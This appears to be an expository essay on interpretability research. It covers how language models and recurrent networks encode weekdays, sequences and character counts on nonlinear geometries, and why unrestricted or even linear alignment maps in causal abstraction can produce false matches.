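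A circle is nonlinear only in a limited sense. Suppose that day k lies at the angle θ = 360k/7 degrees and that the activity is (cos θ, sin θ). A unit whose weights point towards Wednesday receives 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday or Thursday and less on other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. A weighted sum can also pick out any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend. It can't pick out Monday and Wednesday together, because no straight line separates them from the other five. Moving on by a fixed number of days is a rotation, which is linear. If the number of days varies, the network has to multiply:

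cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Pairs of gated units can compute these products.

The 2024 paper reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to add days to a weekday or months to a month. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for this computation in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found a different one. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the residual stream to find a subspace that holds one variable. To test a subspace, they copied its contents from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as if only that variable had changed. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

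At the last token, just before the feedforward part of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could separately swap the starting day or month and the number to be added, with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, they could swap the answer instead. But the circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25, which suggests that the model had not found the answer by moving around the circle. Instead, to add six months to August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the result of such a question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

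The sum itself lies on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 and 24 share a point. Changing these circles changed the model's answers, although the researchers had to amplify the features tenfold. The model therefore uses circular codes for numbers, not months. This may be compatible with the 2024 result, because changing the circle at the word "August" could change which number the model adds.

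The weekday circle does not seem to be continuous either. The 2024 paper suggested that the stretch between two days might encode the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activity steadily around the circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant words such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving the activity halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. Moving it in a direction outside the plane of the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours.

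Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. This makes the circle less of an exception to linear readout, since a weighted sum and threshold can isolate each day.

### A recurrent network that stores symbols by size

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of all sizes tested learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

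The researchers then tried to change individual symbols in the stored state. One method looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, and another for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. A third subtracted a vector for the old symbol and added one for the new symbol, both multiplied by a factor that depended on the position. The networks then repeated the changed sequence correctly at these rates:

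| Size of the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A state with one dimension shows how scaling works. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1, and let the network store

h = x₁ + x₂/2

The four possible values of h are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A threshold at zero recovers x₁, but no single threshold recovers x₂, which is 1 when h is 1.5 or −0.5 and −1 when h is 0.5 or −1.5. Subtracting x₁ from h leaves x₂/2, and a threshold at zero then recovers x₂. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because one has to peel off the layers in order. The network may use its own outputs to remove each layer, since it outputs one symbol at a time and receives each output as its next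 input.

This is the clearest case of a code that a network uses but that no set of separate linear subspaces captures. The whole recurrent network reads the code over several steps, so the case doesn't show that one unit can read such a code in one step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish between writing features linearly and reading them linearly, and this network still writes its code linearly, since changing the symbol at a given position adds a fixed vector.

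Only the smallest networks relied on this code, perhaps for lack of space. A state of 48 numbers has about five for each of the nine positions, while a state of 1,024 has over 100. In the largest networks, however, the scaled vectors worked almost as well as the linear subspaces. A successful intervention therefore does not show that its format is the only one that describes the network.

### Counting characters along a curve

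To break lines at a fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide up the curve, with each feature responding to one stretch of it, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of the animal's surroundings.

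A curve can make a count easier to read linearly. If the stream held the count n along a single direction, a unit with a threshold could check whether n was at least 40 but not whether it was exactly 40. Suppose it holds (n, n²) instead. The weights (2k, −1) then give

2kn − n² = k² − (n − k)²

which is largest when n = k, so a threshold just below k² detects that count alone. One extra dimension lets a weighted sum pick out any count, just as the extra neuron did in the example of the two circles.

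Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that "twist" the curves. With a twist, one head can compare two positions on a curve in a single step. For example, suppose the current count and the line width are angles n and k on a circle. If a head rotates the count by c before comparing the two, its score is cos(n + c − k), which is largest when the line has exactly c left.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence from a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the subspace that held the count had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing the same subspace harmed the predictions more and more. The model came to depend on a flat subspace that contains the curve, which makes the code linear in several dimensions. But removing the subspace would also destroy a count stored along a straight line, so the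 test doesn't show that the curvature matters.

Steering experiments come closer to testing the shape. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines a curve in a model's activity that tracks its estimate of a distribution's average. Moving the activity in a straight line between two points on the curve produced predictions far from any distribution of the right width. Moving it along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

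Some ordered quantities lack such a simple curve. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four, including indentation and bracket nesting depth, in three models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen3 families. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information from many positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

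### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Nonlinear maps could help the search find any variables that are encoded nonlinearly. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a search with no limit on the maps succeeds whatever the network is doing.

In their setting, an algorithm is a set of variables with rules for computing each from earlier ones. An invertible alignment map φ converts a layer's activity h into new coordinates z = φ(h) and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. To test the map, we run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates of one variable from the first run to the second, convert the result back to activity with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish. If its output always matches the algorithm's output after the same substitution, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

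The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activity in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

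Since different inputs produce different activity, the activity in any layer determines the input, and so the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map can give each pattern of activity its own number on every coordinate, because there are more real numbers than patterns, even if the list of patterns is infinite. Suppose input A has the coordinates (1, 1) and input B has (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from B to A gives (2, 1), which no input produces by itself, so the map can convert (2, 1) back into any unused activity. We choose one that makes the network give the output the algorithm would give after this swap. The same method works for every other swap.

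So the map in the proof is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. An unrestricted decoder of the retina has the same problem.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail when a model's last layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be the most likely, although this seems rare in practice.

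### Alignment with untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in the same respect:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to do this and tested whether it first computed the two equalities inside the brackets. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the equalities are easier to find earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights.

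The result was more extreme with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names occur. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They could also match it to the two smallest models after training, although these never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem occurs in practice even where the proof doesn't apply.

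By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the largest model's own performance during training, though the maps sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter and colleagues found this match suggestive but couldn't give a formal reason for it.

The nonlinear maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from their training sentences. They seem to have learned facts about particular names, much as the lookup table in the proof does.

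### New inputs and misleading linear maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply by accepting the theorem. They compare it to an old philosophical argument, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that if the rules for what counts as computation are loose enough, physical systems can count as performing almost any computation. They say the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm describes. But such a claim may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

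Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces are alike in the same respect. If the child computes each equality and then compares them, we would expect success with arrows too. The failure on new names is a similar failure to generalise, and it is a good reason to reject those particular maps. But it doesn't favour linear maps in general, because a nonlinear map that worked for new names would pass. Geiger and colleagues accept this and expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system and task. They mention readout as a plausible motive for linear maps, calling linear decodability "a decent heuristic" for what a downstream system can easily read.

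A linear restriction doesn't prevent all false matches either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose that d is −1 when a sentence is about a man and 1 when it is about a woman, and that the next verb is plural when s is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so s is −1 in each. Now take the coordinates

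z₁ = d, z₂ = s − d

The sentence about the man has z = (−1, 0) and the one about the woman has z = (1, −2). Copying z₁ from the second to the first gives (1, 0). Converting this back gives d = z₁ = 1 and s = z₁ + z₂ = 1, so the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model chooses plural verbs for women, although it never connects the two features without this intervention.

The researchers found such a map in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. It was a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the rotations in common use. The same kind of map appeared to find the variable for carrying a one in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. After a swap that removed the carry, for instance, the model would answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. Yet removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%,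 while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This doesn't prove that the coordinates play no role, since the drop is slightly larger than for random pairs and models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the researchers could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would allow.

### Does readout require linear maps?

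A linear alignment map is less restrictive than a linear decoder. The map only has to place a variable in its own group of coordinates, and the variable can be any function of that group. If a group contains two features a and b, each 1 or −1, copying the group also copies whether a and b agree, as happens when an attention head copies both features. Linear maps can therefore find the weekday circle and the curve of character counts. They can't find the onion code, because its symbols share the same dimensions and an experimenter can't swap them separately.

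As with probes, the right restriction depends on the reader. A row of a weight matrix justifies only linear maps, but a gated unit can also compute whether a and b agree. Readout by such a unit gives no reason to exclude a map such as

(a, b) → (ab, b)

which is reversible for these values, since multiplying ab by b gives back a. With this map, an experimenter could change whether the features agree while leaving b alone. A linear map can't do that, because it has no separate coordinate for the product. So readout supports maps that a specified later component could compute, and these are exactly linear only when the component is.

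A limit of this kind still blocks the proof of Sutter and colleagues, which needs a map that can assign an unrelated number to every input. One or two gated units can't do this, but a whole feedforward part with thousands of units might memorise many of the cases in a test, so using one as the reader would make the restriction much weaker.

Readout also involves only the forward direction of an alignment map. A later component may compute φ, but no component has to compute φ⁻¹, which converts the swapped coordinates back into activity. The lookup table in the proof relies on this inverse to send combinations of coordinates that never occur naturally to whatever activity the proof needs. A linear map has a linear inverse, which limits what the inverse can do, but a nonlinear map would need a further condition, such as that the swapped activity resembles activity that real inputs produce.

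The matches in *Parasite Features* are false even though a later unit could easily read z₁ with a single weight. Researchers therefore have to show that some component reads the variable and uses it as the algorithm requires, as well as showing that it is readable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is.

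An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how examining the component that reads the features can help. One circuit computes D₁, which records whether the first two items match, and D₂, which is the final answer for all four. Its output copies D₂ and never combines it with D₁. A nonlinear map can still recover whether the second two items match by checking whether D₁ and D₂ agree, which makes the circuit look as if it compared the two pairs. The map fails if we allow only variables that the output component computes from D₁ and D₂.

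A similar check is possible in Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 gated units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's units. One could fit an alignment map for the two addends using only functions that these units can compute. One could then compare the map's directions with the units' reading weights and test the map on sums left out of the fitting.
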